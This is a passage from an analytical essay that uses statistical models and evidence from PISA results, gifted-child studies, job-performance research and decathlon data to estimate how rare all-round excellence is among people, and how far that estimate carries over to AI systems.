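Two skills in the same cluster share both *G* and *C*, and two skills in different clusters share only *G*.

In this model, about 1,000 of 8 billion people are in the top 0.1% on all eight skills. If every pair of skills instead had the average correlation, 0.47, the number would be about 700, so clustering does not in itself make all-rounders rarer. But if the two clusters were unrelated, with the correlation within each still at 0.7, the number would be about 7.

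A stronger correlation within clusters can only partly make up for a weak one between them. At best, everyone would have the same rank on every skill in a cluster, and the cluster would then count as a single task. The table gives the expected number of people in the top 0.1% on all eight skills in that best case:

| Correlation between clusters | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight separate skills |
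|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0.008 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.3 | about 120,000 | about 700 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | about 430,000 | about 22,000 | about 1,400 |

If four clusters of skills were uncorrelated, we would expect nobody to qualify, however strongly the skills within each cluster were correlated. A correlation of only 0.3 between the clusters raises the maximum to about 700 people. The weakest correlations between clusters therefore affect the estimate most, because they limit how much the other correlations can raise it. For example, we can't infer much about whether good engineers are persuasive from strong evidence that they are also good researchers.

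When every correlation is at least moderate, correlations within clusters and between clusters matter about equally. In the example with 0.7 within clusters and 0.3 between them, adding 0.1 to the correlation within clusters raises the number from about 1,000 to about 3,600, and adding 0.1 to the correlation between clusters instead raises it to about 3,300.

Tail dependence may vary between clusters too. Demarta and McNeil's *The t Copula and Related Copulas* constructs a grouped t copula that allows this. A forecaster who used it would have to estimate even more parameters from the same few people at the extremes.

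### A single candidate

If each of *N* independent candidates has a chance *q* of passing every task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *Nq* is small, this is close to *Nq*, so doubling the number of candidates nearly doubles the chance. With ten independent candidates that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

Suppose the ten candidates are copies of one AI model. They have the same strengths and weaknesses, so either all of them meet the standard or none does, and the chance stays at 10%. A model's output usually involves some randomness, so one copy may solve a problem that another fails. But a model's rank among workers depends on how it performs over many attempts, which is the same for every copy.

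Different versions of a model fall between independent candidates and identical copies, since their shared design and data tend to carry a weakness from one version to the next. The one-factor formula can describe this with candidates in place of tasks. If ten versions each have a 10% chance of success and their overall standings correlate at 0.8, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, roughly the same as for three independent candidates.

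In all three cases, the expected number of successes is one, because there are ten candidates and each has a 10% chance. Dependence between candidates changes only how the successes are distributed. Independent candidates can produce any number of successes from zero to ten, while copies of one model all succeed if the model is good enough, which has a 10% chance, and otherwise all fail.

Uncertainty about *q* has a similar effect. A forecaster might think there is an even chance that current training methods can never produce such a system, and that otherwise each system has a 20% chance of success. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten systems succeeds is now only 45%. Adding more systems could not raise it above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them can succeed.

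The formula can also underestimate how likely successive versions are to pass. It holds *q* constant, but developers look for weaknesses and try to fix them. If each version repairs some of its predecessor's faults, a later one may be almost certain to pass, even if the first few had almost no chance.

### An agent from the human distribution

So far, every estimate of *q* for people has assumed that the agent's general ability is a draw from the human range. The alternative is to describe an AI system directly by its level and its scatter. Let its average standing across tasks be *m* standard deviations above the average worker, and let its standing on individual tasks vary around that average with a standard deviation of *s*. If this scatter is normal and independent from task to task, the system passes a threshold *t* on one task with probability Φ((*m* − *t*)/*s*). Its chance of passing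 on all *k* tasks is

[Φ((*m* − *t*)/*s*)]^*k*

With *s* = 1, the system's standing varies from task to task as much as workers vary on any one task. For eight tasks the formula then gives:

| Level *m* | Top 10% on all eight | Top 0.1% on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

A system's chance of reaching the top 0.1% on all eight tasks rises from almost zero at level 3 to good at level 5.

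The human estimate is a special case of this formula. In the one-factor model, a person's level is √ρ · *g* and their scatter is √(1 − ρ). Averaging the formula over the human distribution of *g* reproduces the joint top rates in the one-factor table. All-rounders are rare among people because high levels are rare. With ρ = 0.5, only about 60 of 8 billion people would have a level of 4 or more, and probably nobody would reach 5.

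The human base rate therefore determines the estimate only if AI systems stay within the human range of levels. Even a modest chance that they fall outside it makes the base rate almost irrelevant. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a system with *m* = 5 and *s* = 1, that possibility alone adds 8 percentage points to the chance of reaching the top 0.1% on all eight tasks, which is about 470,000 times the human rate at ρ = 0.5. The dispute is then about how likely such a system is, which can't be settled by counting human all-rounders.

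Measuring *m* gets harder once a system outperforms everyone. A bell curve puts hardly anyone alive more than 6.3 standard deviations above average, so systems at levels 7 and 10 would both usually outrank every worker. Telling them apart would require a measure that still works beyond the human range, such as time taken or errors made.

A system can have a high level without being the best among its rivals. Suppose that ten systems all have *m* = 5 and *s* = 1, with independent scatter. Each has an 80% chance of reaching the top 0.1% of workers on all eight tasks. But each has only a 1 in 10 chance of leading the other nine on any given task, so its chance of leading on all eight is 10⁻⁸. This supports the proponent's claim about beating people and AI systems together, as long as no system is well ahead of the others in general ability.

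Scatter decides how far above the human range a system has to be. For an even chance of passing every task, its level must be *t* + *s* · Φ⁻¹(0.5^(1/*k*)). The last factor is about 1.39 for eight tasks and 2.46 for a hundred, which gives these levels:

| Scatter *s* | Top 10%, eight tasks | Top 0.1%, eight tasks | Top 0.1%, a hundred tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
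| 2 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

A system with a scatter of 3 needs a higher level to reach the top 10% on eight tasks than a system with a scatter of 1 needs to reach the top 0.1% on the same tasks. Adding tasks also raises the required level far more for an uneven system. Going from eight tasks to a hundred raises it by about half a standard deviation when the scatter is 0.5, and by more than three when the scatter is 3.

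If scatter grows along with the level, raising the level may never be enough for an agent to reliably pass all eight tasks. However high the level, the chance of passing all eight can't exceed 83% if *s* is always half of *m*, or 25% if *s* always equals *m*. Comparisons of AI systems with workers can show how large the scatter is and whether it grows.

Assuming normal scatter may overestimate AI systems' chances, because it makes very large weaknesses rare once a system's average level is high. If each task has a 5% chance of requiring something the system cannot do, such as handling physical objects, its chance of passing all eight tasks is at most about 66%, and its chance of passing a hundred is at most about 0.6%. Raising its average level would not change those limits unless the system also became able to do those things.

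## Evidence from human test scores

In the one-factor model, the number of people in the top 0.1% on all eight skills ranges from zero to millions, depending on how strongly the skills correlate. Psychologists have measured such correlations since at least 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that children's marks in different school subjects were positively correlated and proposed a general factor to explain the correlations. Later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test.

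The American psychologist John Carroll published a large synthesis of this research in 1993. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) describes it as supporting a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top and several group factors beneath it. Each group factor covers a family of related abilities, much like the term *C* in the cluster model. Two tests from the same family therefore correlate more strongly than two from different families, so no single correlation holds for every pair of human abilities.

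The general factor's share of the variance in scores corresponds to ρ in the one-factor model. The ρ = 0.5 column of the table therefore applies when the share is 50%, and the ρ = 0.3 column when it is 30%.

### Mathematical and verbal reasoning

Lubinski and colleagues studied children who had taken the SAT before age 13 through talent searches, which invited pupils with high scores on ordinary school tests. Among all the children in the searches, mathematical and verbal scores correlated at about 0.55, close to the ρ = 0.5 column. Two biases probably make this figure too low for the whole population.

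One is measurement error. A score depends partly on luck, such as a good guess or a headache, and luck on one test is mostly unrelated to luck on another. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that is not due to such luck. The correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, a correlation of 0.55 between scores would imply a correlation of about 0.61 between abilities.

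The other bias is *range restriction*, which occurs when a sample leaves out much of the population's variation. The children in the talent searches were roughly the top 3% in general ability, so they varied less in it than children usually do. If two tests correlate at 0.7 in the whole population, they would correlate at only about 0.22 among children selected as exactly the top 3% in general ability. A correlation of 0.55 after such strict selection would imply a correlation of about 0.91 in the whole population. Real talent searches select less precisely, because school tests are imperfect measures of general ability, so the true figure is probably below 0.91 but well above 0.55.

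### Pupils who are top in every subject

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). It calls pupils at the two highest proficiency levels top performers. The OECD's *Who are the academic all-rounders?* (2013) counts how many pupils are top performers in each combination of subjects, using results from 2009. Adding up its categories gives these averages across OECD countries:

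| Top performer in | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| Reading | 7.7% |
| Mathematics | 12.8% |
| Science | 8.6% |
| At least one subject | 16.3% |
| All three subjects | 4.1% |
| All three, if the subjects were independent | 0.085% |

The share of pupils who are top performers in all three subjects is nearly 50 times what it would be if performance in each subject were independent. It is more than half of the maximum possible, 7.7%, which is the share who are top performers in reading. Of the top performers in reading, 53% are also top performers in both other subjects, although excellence in every subject is rare among pupils overall, as the OECD says.

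If scores are jointly normal, these overlaps imply correlations of about 0.79 between reading and mathematics, 0.85 between reading and science, and 0.87 between mathematics and science. The nearest column in the one-factor table is ρ = 0.8, where about 250,000 people are in the top 0.1% on all eight skills.

The three-subject figure also provides a small test of the normal model. The model predicts from the three pairwise correlations alone that 4.2% of pupils will be top in all three subjects, close to the actual 4.1%. So at thresholds near the top 10%, the model fits without any extra tendency for extreme scores to occur together. This is weak evidence about the top 0.1%, where the normal and t copulas differ most.

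Later results show the same pattern. The OECD's *What can students do in mathematics, reading and science?* reports that about 9% of pupils were top performers in mathematics in 2022, and about 7% in each of reading and science. If the correlations between subjects were the same as in 2009, about 3% of pupils would have been top performers in all three. In 2025 PISA added a test of computational problem solving, in which pupils use tools such as simple programs and simulations. According to the OECD (2026), almost two-thirds of pupils reached the relevant level on this test, and half of all pupils both reached it and showed basic proficiency in the three main subjects. If the four results were independent, only about a quarter would have done both.

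However, these correlations are probably higher than those among the rarity argument's eight areas. School subjects overlap. The OECD notes that reading skills underpin learning across the curriculum, so a weak reader is at a disadvantage in mathematics and science too. Differences between schools may also raise the correlations. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, 31% of the variation in science scores within countries is between schools, and a school that teaches one subject well may well be good at teaching the others. Any luck left in the scores would have the opposite effect, making the subjects look less related than they are.

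More importantly, nearly all 15-year-olds still study all three subjects, while the rarity argument is about adults, who have spent years training in one field and neglecting others. PISA therefore measures how closely abilities go together before most specialisation. It is good evidence that people who excel in one academic subject rarely lack the general ability to do well in a second, but much weaker evidence that a top engineer will also be a top negotiator.

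The share of all-rounders also varies widely between countries. In 2009 it was 14.6% in Shanghai, 12.3% in Singapore and below 1% in Chile, Mexico and Turkey. Singapore and Korea had similar average scores in each subject, but only 7% of Korean pupils were top performers in all three. In Switzerland, an unusually high 24.1% of pupils were top performers in mathematics, but only 8.1% were in reading. Even among people, the share of all-rounders in one population may be a poor guide to the share in another.

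### Ability combined with character

How well someone works depends on personality as well as ability. *The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) estimates how many people score high on intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability, the three traits that Gignac considers most predictive of success in study and work. He took the correlations between them from earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Intelligence is almost uncorrelated with conscientiousness (−0.03) and emotional stability (0.07), while those two traits correlate with each other at 0.42.

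Gignac then simulated 20 million people from a joint normal distribution with these correlations and counted those above each threshold on all three traits. The last column below shows what the result would be if the traits were independent.

| At least this far above average on all three | Simulated cases per million | If independent, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 162,733 | 125,000 |
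| 1 standard deviation | 9,366 | about 4,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 85 | 12 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

About 16% of the simulated people were above average on all three traits, and 0.94% were at least one standard deviation above average on all three. Only one person was at least three standard deviations above. Gignac concludes that employers should expect fewer exceptional candidates and think more highly of people who are moderately good on all three.

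These counts are calculations from published correlations, not observations. If the correlations are wrong or the traits are not jointly normal at the extremes, the counts are wrong too. Gignac's narrow confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the simulation. The 0.42 correlation is corrected for measurement error, and the same meta-analysis gives 0.31 with one questionnaire and 0.68 with another. Using those two values instead changes the 85 per million to roughly 60 and 190.

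The count of only one person at three standard deviations is also less discouraging than it looks. The model predicts about two such people in 20 million, which would mean several hundred among 8 billion.

The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* reports a similar count of actual pupils. In OECD countries, 14% are both proficient across the four tests and engaged, meaning that they describe themselves as curious, persevering, and willing to set goals and seek help. If proficiency here means the basic standard that about half of pupils reach, a little over a quarter of proficient pupils are also engaged. The school systems that lead on proficiency only partly overlap with those that lead on engagement, which fits Gignac's assumption that ability and character are weakly related. This is only loose support because pupils in different cultures may rate themselves differently,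 and a pattern across countries may not hold across individuals.

Gignac's correlations average about 0.15 across the three pairs, well below those between school subjects. That would put people between the ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.3 columns, where the rarity argument is strongest. But these traits help people acquire and use skills rather than being skills themselves, and weakly related traits can produce strongly related skills. For example, if two skills each get half their variance from the same equal mix of three unrelated traits, the skills correlate at 0.5.

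The correlation can be much lower between skills that draw on different traits. Someone could need exceptional intelligence for research and exceptional calm to run an organisation in a crisis, and intelligence barely predicts calm. Gignac's estimate therefore matters most for areas that combine technical work with managing people.

### Combining several scores

Schools that select gifted pupils have to decide whether a pupil who does well on only some tests qualifies. Under an "and" rule, a pupil must pass every test. Under an "or" rule, one pass is enough. Under a "mean" rule, the pupil's average score must reach a threshold, so a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another.

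McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, examine how the rule for combining scores affects the number of pupils selected, how much their abilities vary and how well the selection works. They also simulate the complicated system that the US state of Georgia requires. *How You Identify Determines Who You Identify* (2026) models 64 identification systems with data from 40,834 pupils in 519 American elementary schools and compares the effects of tests, norms, cut-offs and combination rules.

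The one-factor model shows how large the effect of the rule can be. For eight skills and a threshold at the top 10%, it gives these shares of people who qualify:

| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And": all eight skills pass | 0.000001% | 0.24% | 2.0% |
| "Mean": the average of the eight passes | 0.014% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| "Or": at least one skill passes | 57% | 37% | 24% |

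At ρ = 0.5, about 18 times as many people pass under the "mean" rule as under the "and" rule, and about 150 times as many pass under the "or" rule. These differences shrink as the correlation gets stronger. The share of real pupils who are top performers in PISA also depends on the rule, at 4.1% under an "and" rule and 16.3% under an "or" rule.

Part of the gap comes from measurement error. Suppose a pupil who deserves to pass has an 80% chance of doing so on each of three tests. If luck on the tests is independent, the "and" rule rejects that pupil about half the time. The "or" rule admits a pupil who doesn't deserve to pass, and has a 5% chance on each test, about 14% of the time. Under the "mean" rule, good and bad luck partly cancel. Counting only people who score in the top group on every one of many tests applies the "and" rule, so it will miss many who have the ability.

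The argument that all-rounders are rare counts only people who are outstanding in every skill. Far more people have an outstanding average, so much of the apparent rarity comes from the choice to require every skill.

### Correlations among the most able

Spearman also suggested that the general factor matters less among people with higher ability. Psychologists call this the *law of diminishing returns*. If it holds, a correlation measured across the whole population would overestimate how many people are in the top 0.1% on everything.

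Comparing correlations between test scores in high-scoring and low-scoring groups can give a misleading picture of how closely the underlying abilities are related. One group may have a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower its correlations. A test may also be too easy for the most able people, so that they bunch near the maximum score. This hides the differences between them and lowers the test's correlation with other tests, even if the abilities are just as closely related.

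The same model can describe both ends of the PISA scale, so correlations inferred from top performers can be tested on low performers. In 2022, 31% of pupils in OECD countries were low performers in mathematics, 26% in reading and 24% in science. The OECD puts the share who were low in all three at 16%. That share would be about 2% if the subjects were independent, while the correlations inferred from the top performers of 2009 predict 15.9%.

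School subjects seem about as closely correlated among strong pupils as among weak ones. If the correlations had been 0.1 higher at the bottom than at the top, the share scoring low in all three subjects would have been three or four percentage points larger. The comparison combines data from two years and uses averages across countries, so it could miss a small difference. It also covers only about the top tenth of pupils.

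The children studied by Lubinski and colleagues reach much further into the tail. From the talent searches, the researchers selected 320 who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or at least 630 in verbal reasoning before age 13. Each of these scores puts a child in about the top 1 in 10,000. The researchers divided them into three groups according to whether the two scores differed by more than one standard deviation:

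| Group | Children | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in mathematics | 185 | 729 | 473 |
| Stronger in verbal reasoning | 73 | 556 | 660 |
| Even | 62 | 719 | 632 |
| All children in the talent searches | – | about 430 | about 370 |

If abilities became less related at the top, children with extreme mathematics scores would have lower verbal scores than the overall correlation predicts. The 247 children in the mathematical and even groups averaged about 726 in mathematics, roughly 3.5 standard deviations above the average for the talent searches. With a correlation of 0.55, their verbal scores should average about 1.9 standard deviations above the talent search average, which is 514, and they averaged 513. The check is approximate because some children in the even group may have qualified only on their verbal scores.

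The same calculation in the other direction gives an average mathematics score of 631 for the verbal and even groups, compared with a predicted 603. This result is less reliable, because many of the even group probably qualified only in mathematics. Neither result suggests that the link weakens, but both cover only two kinds of reasoning in one sample, and the link could differ for more varied abilities.

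### Uneven profiles at the top

Of the 320 children, 258 (81%) had an uneven profile. If the correlation is 0.55, a child with a mathematics score of 726 would have about a 3% chance of reaching 630 on the verbal test.

The selection method exaggerates the unevenness. A child could qualify on either test, so the sample includes many who were extraordinary at one thing and less so at the other. It leaves out children who narrowly missed both cut-offs, whose two scores were often close together. Selecting children on their combined score would have produced more even profiles. The 81% is therefore the share of uneven profiles among people who are extreme on at least one of two abilities, not among highly able people in general.

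The children were also well above average in their weaker ability. Those who were stronger in mathematics averaged nearly 1.4 standard deviations above the talent-search average on the verbal test. That is about the top 9% of a group that was roughly the top 3%, so a typical member might have been in the top 0.3% of all children of that age. The verbal group did about as well in mathematics. These children would have met a threshold of the top 1% on both abilities but not one of the top 1 in 10,000, so whether their scores count as evidence for or against all-rounders depends on the threshold.

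At about age 13, 108 of them also took a third test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, which involves completing abstract visual patterns. They averaged 29.0 points, while a comparison sample of university students averaged 21.7, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Children chosen for extreme mathematical or verbal scores therefore also scored well above the average university student on a test not used to select them.

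Small differences between a person's abilities can still become large differences between their skills, because people tend to pursue what they are best at. Ten years later, 69% of the mathematical group had taken or intended to take a first degree in mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences, compared with 29% of the verbal group, even though the verbal group also had the ability to do well in mathematics. For the humanities and arts, the shares were 8% of the mathematical group and 42% of the verbal group.

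## Evidence from human work and elite performance

Test scores probably make outperforming workers in many fields look easier than it is, because those workers chose their field, got hired in it and spent years learning it. Someone can rank near the top on every test and still rank low among workers in most occupations.

### How the choice of occupation raises the bar

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described people who choose between fishing and hunting according to which pays them more. *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, a teaching note, explains that their choices depend on how widely each skill varies and how strongly the two skills correlate. Because people select their work this way, skill among the workers in an occupation is distributed differently from skill in the population, as Heckman's *Generalized Roy Model* (2021) points out.

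Suppose that the two occupations are engineering and negotiation. Skill at each follows a bell curve, the two skills correlate at 0.5, and everyone takes the job they are better at. Engineers then average 0.4 standard deviations above the population at engineering, and negotiators do equally well at negotiation. An outsider's rank drops when the comparison changes from all adults to the people in the occupation:

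| Share of all adults the outsider outperforms | Share of workers in the occupation the outsider outperforms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% |

About 3.2% of people are in the top 10% of all adults at both skills, but only about 1.5% would be in the top 10% of workers in both occupations.

The effect grows with the number of occupations. If everyone worked in whichever of eight occupations they were best at, the top 0.1% of workers in each would be roughly the top 0.013% of the population at that skill. With a correlation of 0.5 between skills, the expected number of people who match the top 0.1% of workers in all eight falls from about 1,400 to about 26.

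Training can matter even more. Suppose training adds two standard deviations to each worker's skill in their own field and nothing in the others. Only about 70 of 8 billion people would reach the top 0.1% of workers in any one field without training for it, and we would expect nobody to do so in seven at once. If everyone could train fully in all eight, the expected number of all-rounders would return to 26. In this example, all-rounders disappear because people can train in only one field, and that limit may not apply to an AI system.

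Self-selection can also mislead a researcher who measures the correlation within an occupation. In the two-occupation example, engineering and negotiation correlate at 0.78 among engineers, compared with 0.5 in the population. No engineer is better at negotiation than at engineering, so the gap between the two skills varies less among engineers than in the population.

Self-selection also does not always raise the average skill of workers in both occupations. *Comparative Advantage* (Autor, 2026) distinguishes positive from negative selection into an occupation. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.7 and average pay is the same in both occupations, but skill affects pay 2.5 times as much in the first. The most able people mostly choose the first, and those who choose the second average about 0.3 standard deviations below the population mean in the second skill.

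Real labour markets are also more complicated than Roy's model. Heckman (2022) reports in *Multiple Skills* that US earnings in manufacturing and other industries don't fit a version of the model in which only the constant term of each sector's wage formula can change. The direction of the effect is plausible for most skilled occupations, but its size is uncertain.

### Performance at work

For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability test scores and job performance was 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. Many of the studies tested current employees who hadn't been hired on those test scores, so the samples were probably missing less of the variation in scores than the correction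 assumed. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can still be substantial in such studies, which would make the 0.31 estimate too low.

If performance in two occupations shared only general ability, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with ability. That gives about 0.10 with the newer estimate and 0.26 with the older one. Both are below 0.28, the correlation at which, under the one-factor model, the expected number of people among 8 billion in the top 0.1% on all eight skills is one. The true correlation is probably higher, because conscientiousness, health and social skill also help in many jobs. Still, these figures support the rarity argument better than the test scores do.

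Performance on different parts of the same job is much more closely related. *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies in which supervisors or colleagues rated several aspects of an employee's work. Part of the correlation between ratings comes from the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression of someone affects every rating. After correction for this and other measurement errors, a general factor accounted for 60% of the variance. That would correspond to ρ = 0.6 in the one-factor model, but only for the parts of a job that one person already does and has trained for.

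Neither result shows how one person would perform in several occupations. The first compares people's test scores with their work in one job, and the second compares parts of one job. Measuring this directly would require the same people to train fully in several occupations and then work in each, and there seems to be no large dataset of this kind. Pay records show what people earn in the work they chose, so economists have to estimate what they would have earned in other occupations. People who change careers provide imperfect evidence, because they usually move to work they expect to suit them.

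### Athletes who train for ten events

The decathlon is closer to a direct test. Each athlete trains for ten events, including sprints, throws, jumps and a 1,500-metre run, and officials measure every athlete in the same way. The results can be compared with those of specialists in each event.

A decathlete's score is the sum of points from ten events. Edouard and Pruvost, in *Ten events. The need for a decathlete to optimise their training*, report Kévin Mayer's world record of 9,126 points. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, calculate that an athlete who matched the world record in every event would score 12,676. One who matched the best mark ever set in each event during a decathlon would score 10,669. The best all-rounder is therefore well behind the best specialists, and also behind a composite of all-rounders' best performances.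 But matching ten world records is a far stricter standard than ranking in the top 0.1% of athletes in ten events.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether being good at one event makes an athlete worse at another. Van Damme and colleagues (2002) studied about 600 world-class decathletes. According to HealthDay's *The Ten-Sport Trade-Off* (2002), the good sprinters among the 600 were also good at endurance, but among the best 100, the really good sprinters were poor endurance athletes. The team then compared pairs of events across all 600, adjusting for each athlete's average in the other eight, and again found trade-offs, mainly between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres.

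Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade offs and individual quality*, reject both methods. They argue that keeping only the top performers guarantees a negative correlation even when no trade-off exists, and that controlling for all the other events removes too much of what two events share. Selection can produce a negative correlation, though it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the 1,500 metres correlates at 0.2 with every other event, and the other nine correlate with one another at 0.5. If we keep the 100 highest totals out of 600, the correlation of 0.2 becomes about −0.05, while the correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.12. We would therefore expect a weak negative correlation between the 1,500 metres and the other events among the best decathletes, even if there were no trade-off between speed and endurance.

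Walker and Caddigan's own data covered 611 American college decathletes. All 45 correlations between events were positive, ranging from 0.2 to 0.84, and the weakest mostly involved the 1,500 metres. After they removed a general factor of athletic quality, most of the remaining correlations were smaller than 0.1, and the one between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres was −0.07. They estimated that changing an athlete's body so that he ran the 1,500 metres 42.7 seconds faster, enough to move him from the middle of the group to the top 2.5%, would slow his 100 metres by only 0.064 seconds.

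This resembles the one-factor model. But Walker and Caddigan warn that the general factor mixes lasting physical traits with training, diet and health. It also may not have a single cause, since their simulations produced an apparent general factor where none existed.

Larger studies of elite athletes do report trade-offs. In *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, Careau and Wilson (2017) followed 1,369 athletes through 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons (similar contests with seven events). They found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running after allowing for age, experience and wind. Nguyen and colleagues also estimate that faster sprinting goes with slower 1,500-metre times, after allowing for age and earlier events. They caution, though, that their data include only high-scoring decathletes, and so leave out specialists who are weak in the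 other events. Careau and Wilson's results may be affected by the same kind of selection.

Evidence is also mixed on whether all-round or specialised athletes do better in combined events. Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, examined 92 Olympic decathletes and concluded that success requires fairly high performance in every event. But in *Structural Analysis of Women's Heptathlon*, performances by athletes with specialised profiles averaged 6,518 points, compared with 6,349 for generalists. The specialists still competed in all seven events, so a top all-rounder can be uneven as long as no weakness is severe.

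Some of the apparent trade-offs may come from how athletes spend their training time. Harmon Brown, a coach, told HealthDay that most decathletes don't train much for the 1,500 metres because it takes a lot of time and is only one event of ten. Their slow times may therefore reflect training choices as well as physical limits. AI systems don't have muscles but do have limited training budgets, so only the first explanation could apply to them.

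### Practice in several fields

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, chess, classical music and other fields. They found that the world's best performers generally had not specialised early, which suggests that time spent on one field does not always come at the expense of another.

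The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In sport, 82% of international-level juniors did not reach that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. About 13% of those who reached international level at either stage did so at both. But the odds of becoming an international-level adult were about 49 times as high for successful juniors as for everyone else. Early success can therefore strongly predict adult success even when most top adults were not top juniors, because far more people start outside the successful group.

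World-class adult athletes had practised their own sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes. On average, the world-class athletes had taken part in two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had also studied or worked in more fields than winners of national science awards. Operas were more successful when their composers had already written more works across all genres, but less successful when they had written more operas in the same genre. In sport, science and music, the more successful group had practised more broadly than the less successful one, by 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations.

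Similarly, the chess players who ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. This comparison includes only 24 players.

Critics suspect that these patterns come from studying only the elite. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, but selecting elite performers reverses the correlation. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raises the same concern using the NBA as an example. Short players do well there because they have to be exceptionally skilled to get in, so height can look unimportant among professionals even though it helps.

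The objection depends on how people enter the sample. If early and adult performance are jointly normal, selecting on adult performance alone weakens a positive correlation but can't reverse it. A reversal requires early success to affect who stays in the sample, an assumption made in a reader's comment on The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*. This could happen if sports federations kept supporting former junior stars who were no longer improving. Güllich and colleagues reply that restriction of range and regression to the mean can't explain a negative relation, but their reply doesn't rule out this kind of selection. Their results show that many people reach the top without specialising early, but are weaker evidence that broad practice causes success.

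Even if broad practice helps, it doesn't follow that all-rounders are common. The athletes practised other sports, but the review measures their success in only one. The review suggests that trying several fields helps people find the one that suits them best, makes them better learners and lowers the risk of burnout or injury. Finding a better-suited field leads people to specialise later, but they still specialise. If broad training also makes AI systems better learners, training on one field could improve performance in another.

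### Why people specialise

People have limited time to learn. If reaching the top of a field took 10,000 hours, reaching it in eight would take 80,000, or 40 years of full-time work. Skills also fade without practice and fields change, so someone learning the eighth field would have to keep practicing and studying the first seven. These limits would make people who excel in many fields rare even if every ability were perfectly correlated.

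Trade then rewards people for concentrating on one field. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* cites Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the eighteen operations of making a pin among workers raised output, partly because workers lost less time between tasks. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why specialising can raise total output even when one agent is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft ten contracts or design ten parts in an hour, and an engineer can draft one contract or design five parts. For each contract, the system gives up one part and the engineer gives up five. If the system's time is scarce, total output is higher when the system concentrates on contracts and the engineer on parts.

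But comparative advantage determines what an agent does, not what it can do. The system in the example is still twice as good at designing parts. For people, the work they do affects what they can do, because someone who spends a career on contracts doesn't learn to design parts, or gradually forgets how. The rarity argument depends on this connection, because its evidence that few agents could excel in every field comes from human careers.

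### Which causes carry over to AI systems

Limited learning time doesn't constrain an AI system in the same way it constrains a person. Developers can run training on many machines at once, and every copy of the finished system has the same skills, whereas each new generation of people has to learn them again. If training in another field costs $10 million and a million copies use the result, the cost is $10 per copy.

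A trained model whose parameters stay fixed also doesn't lose skills it isn't using, so a year of legal work won't make it worse at chemistry. Further training can damage earlier skills (*catastrophic forgetting*), but developers can mix in older material or keep the previous version. Knowledge still goes out of date in fields that change, so keeping a model current takes some work.

Gains from trade persist as long as computing power is scarce. A developer might use a large system only for work where its advantage is greatest and give routine tasks to smaller, cheaper systems. The large system could still outperform workers at the routine tasks.

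The cost of training is a more serious reason to expect specialisation. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* accepts that broad training has a statistical advantage, but says a general system may need significantly more computing resources than specialised ones. It points to science, where researchers have formed specialised communities. If a developer could spend the same budget on one field or divide it among eight, the specialised system might well be better in its field. The size of its lead would depend on how much training in one field helps with the others.

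The paper's strongest opposing evidence concerns this kind of transfer. The paper cites scaling laws as a reason for interest in systems that learn from all sorts of data. These laws describe how language models improve predictably as developers increase the models' size and training data. The paper also cites *Stein's paradox*, which applies to estimating three or more unknown quantities from noisy measurements. Using all the measurements to adjust each estimate gives a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity separately, even if the quantities are unrelated.

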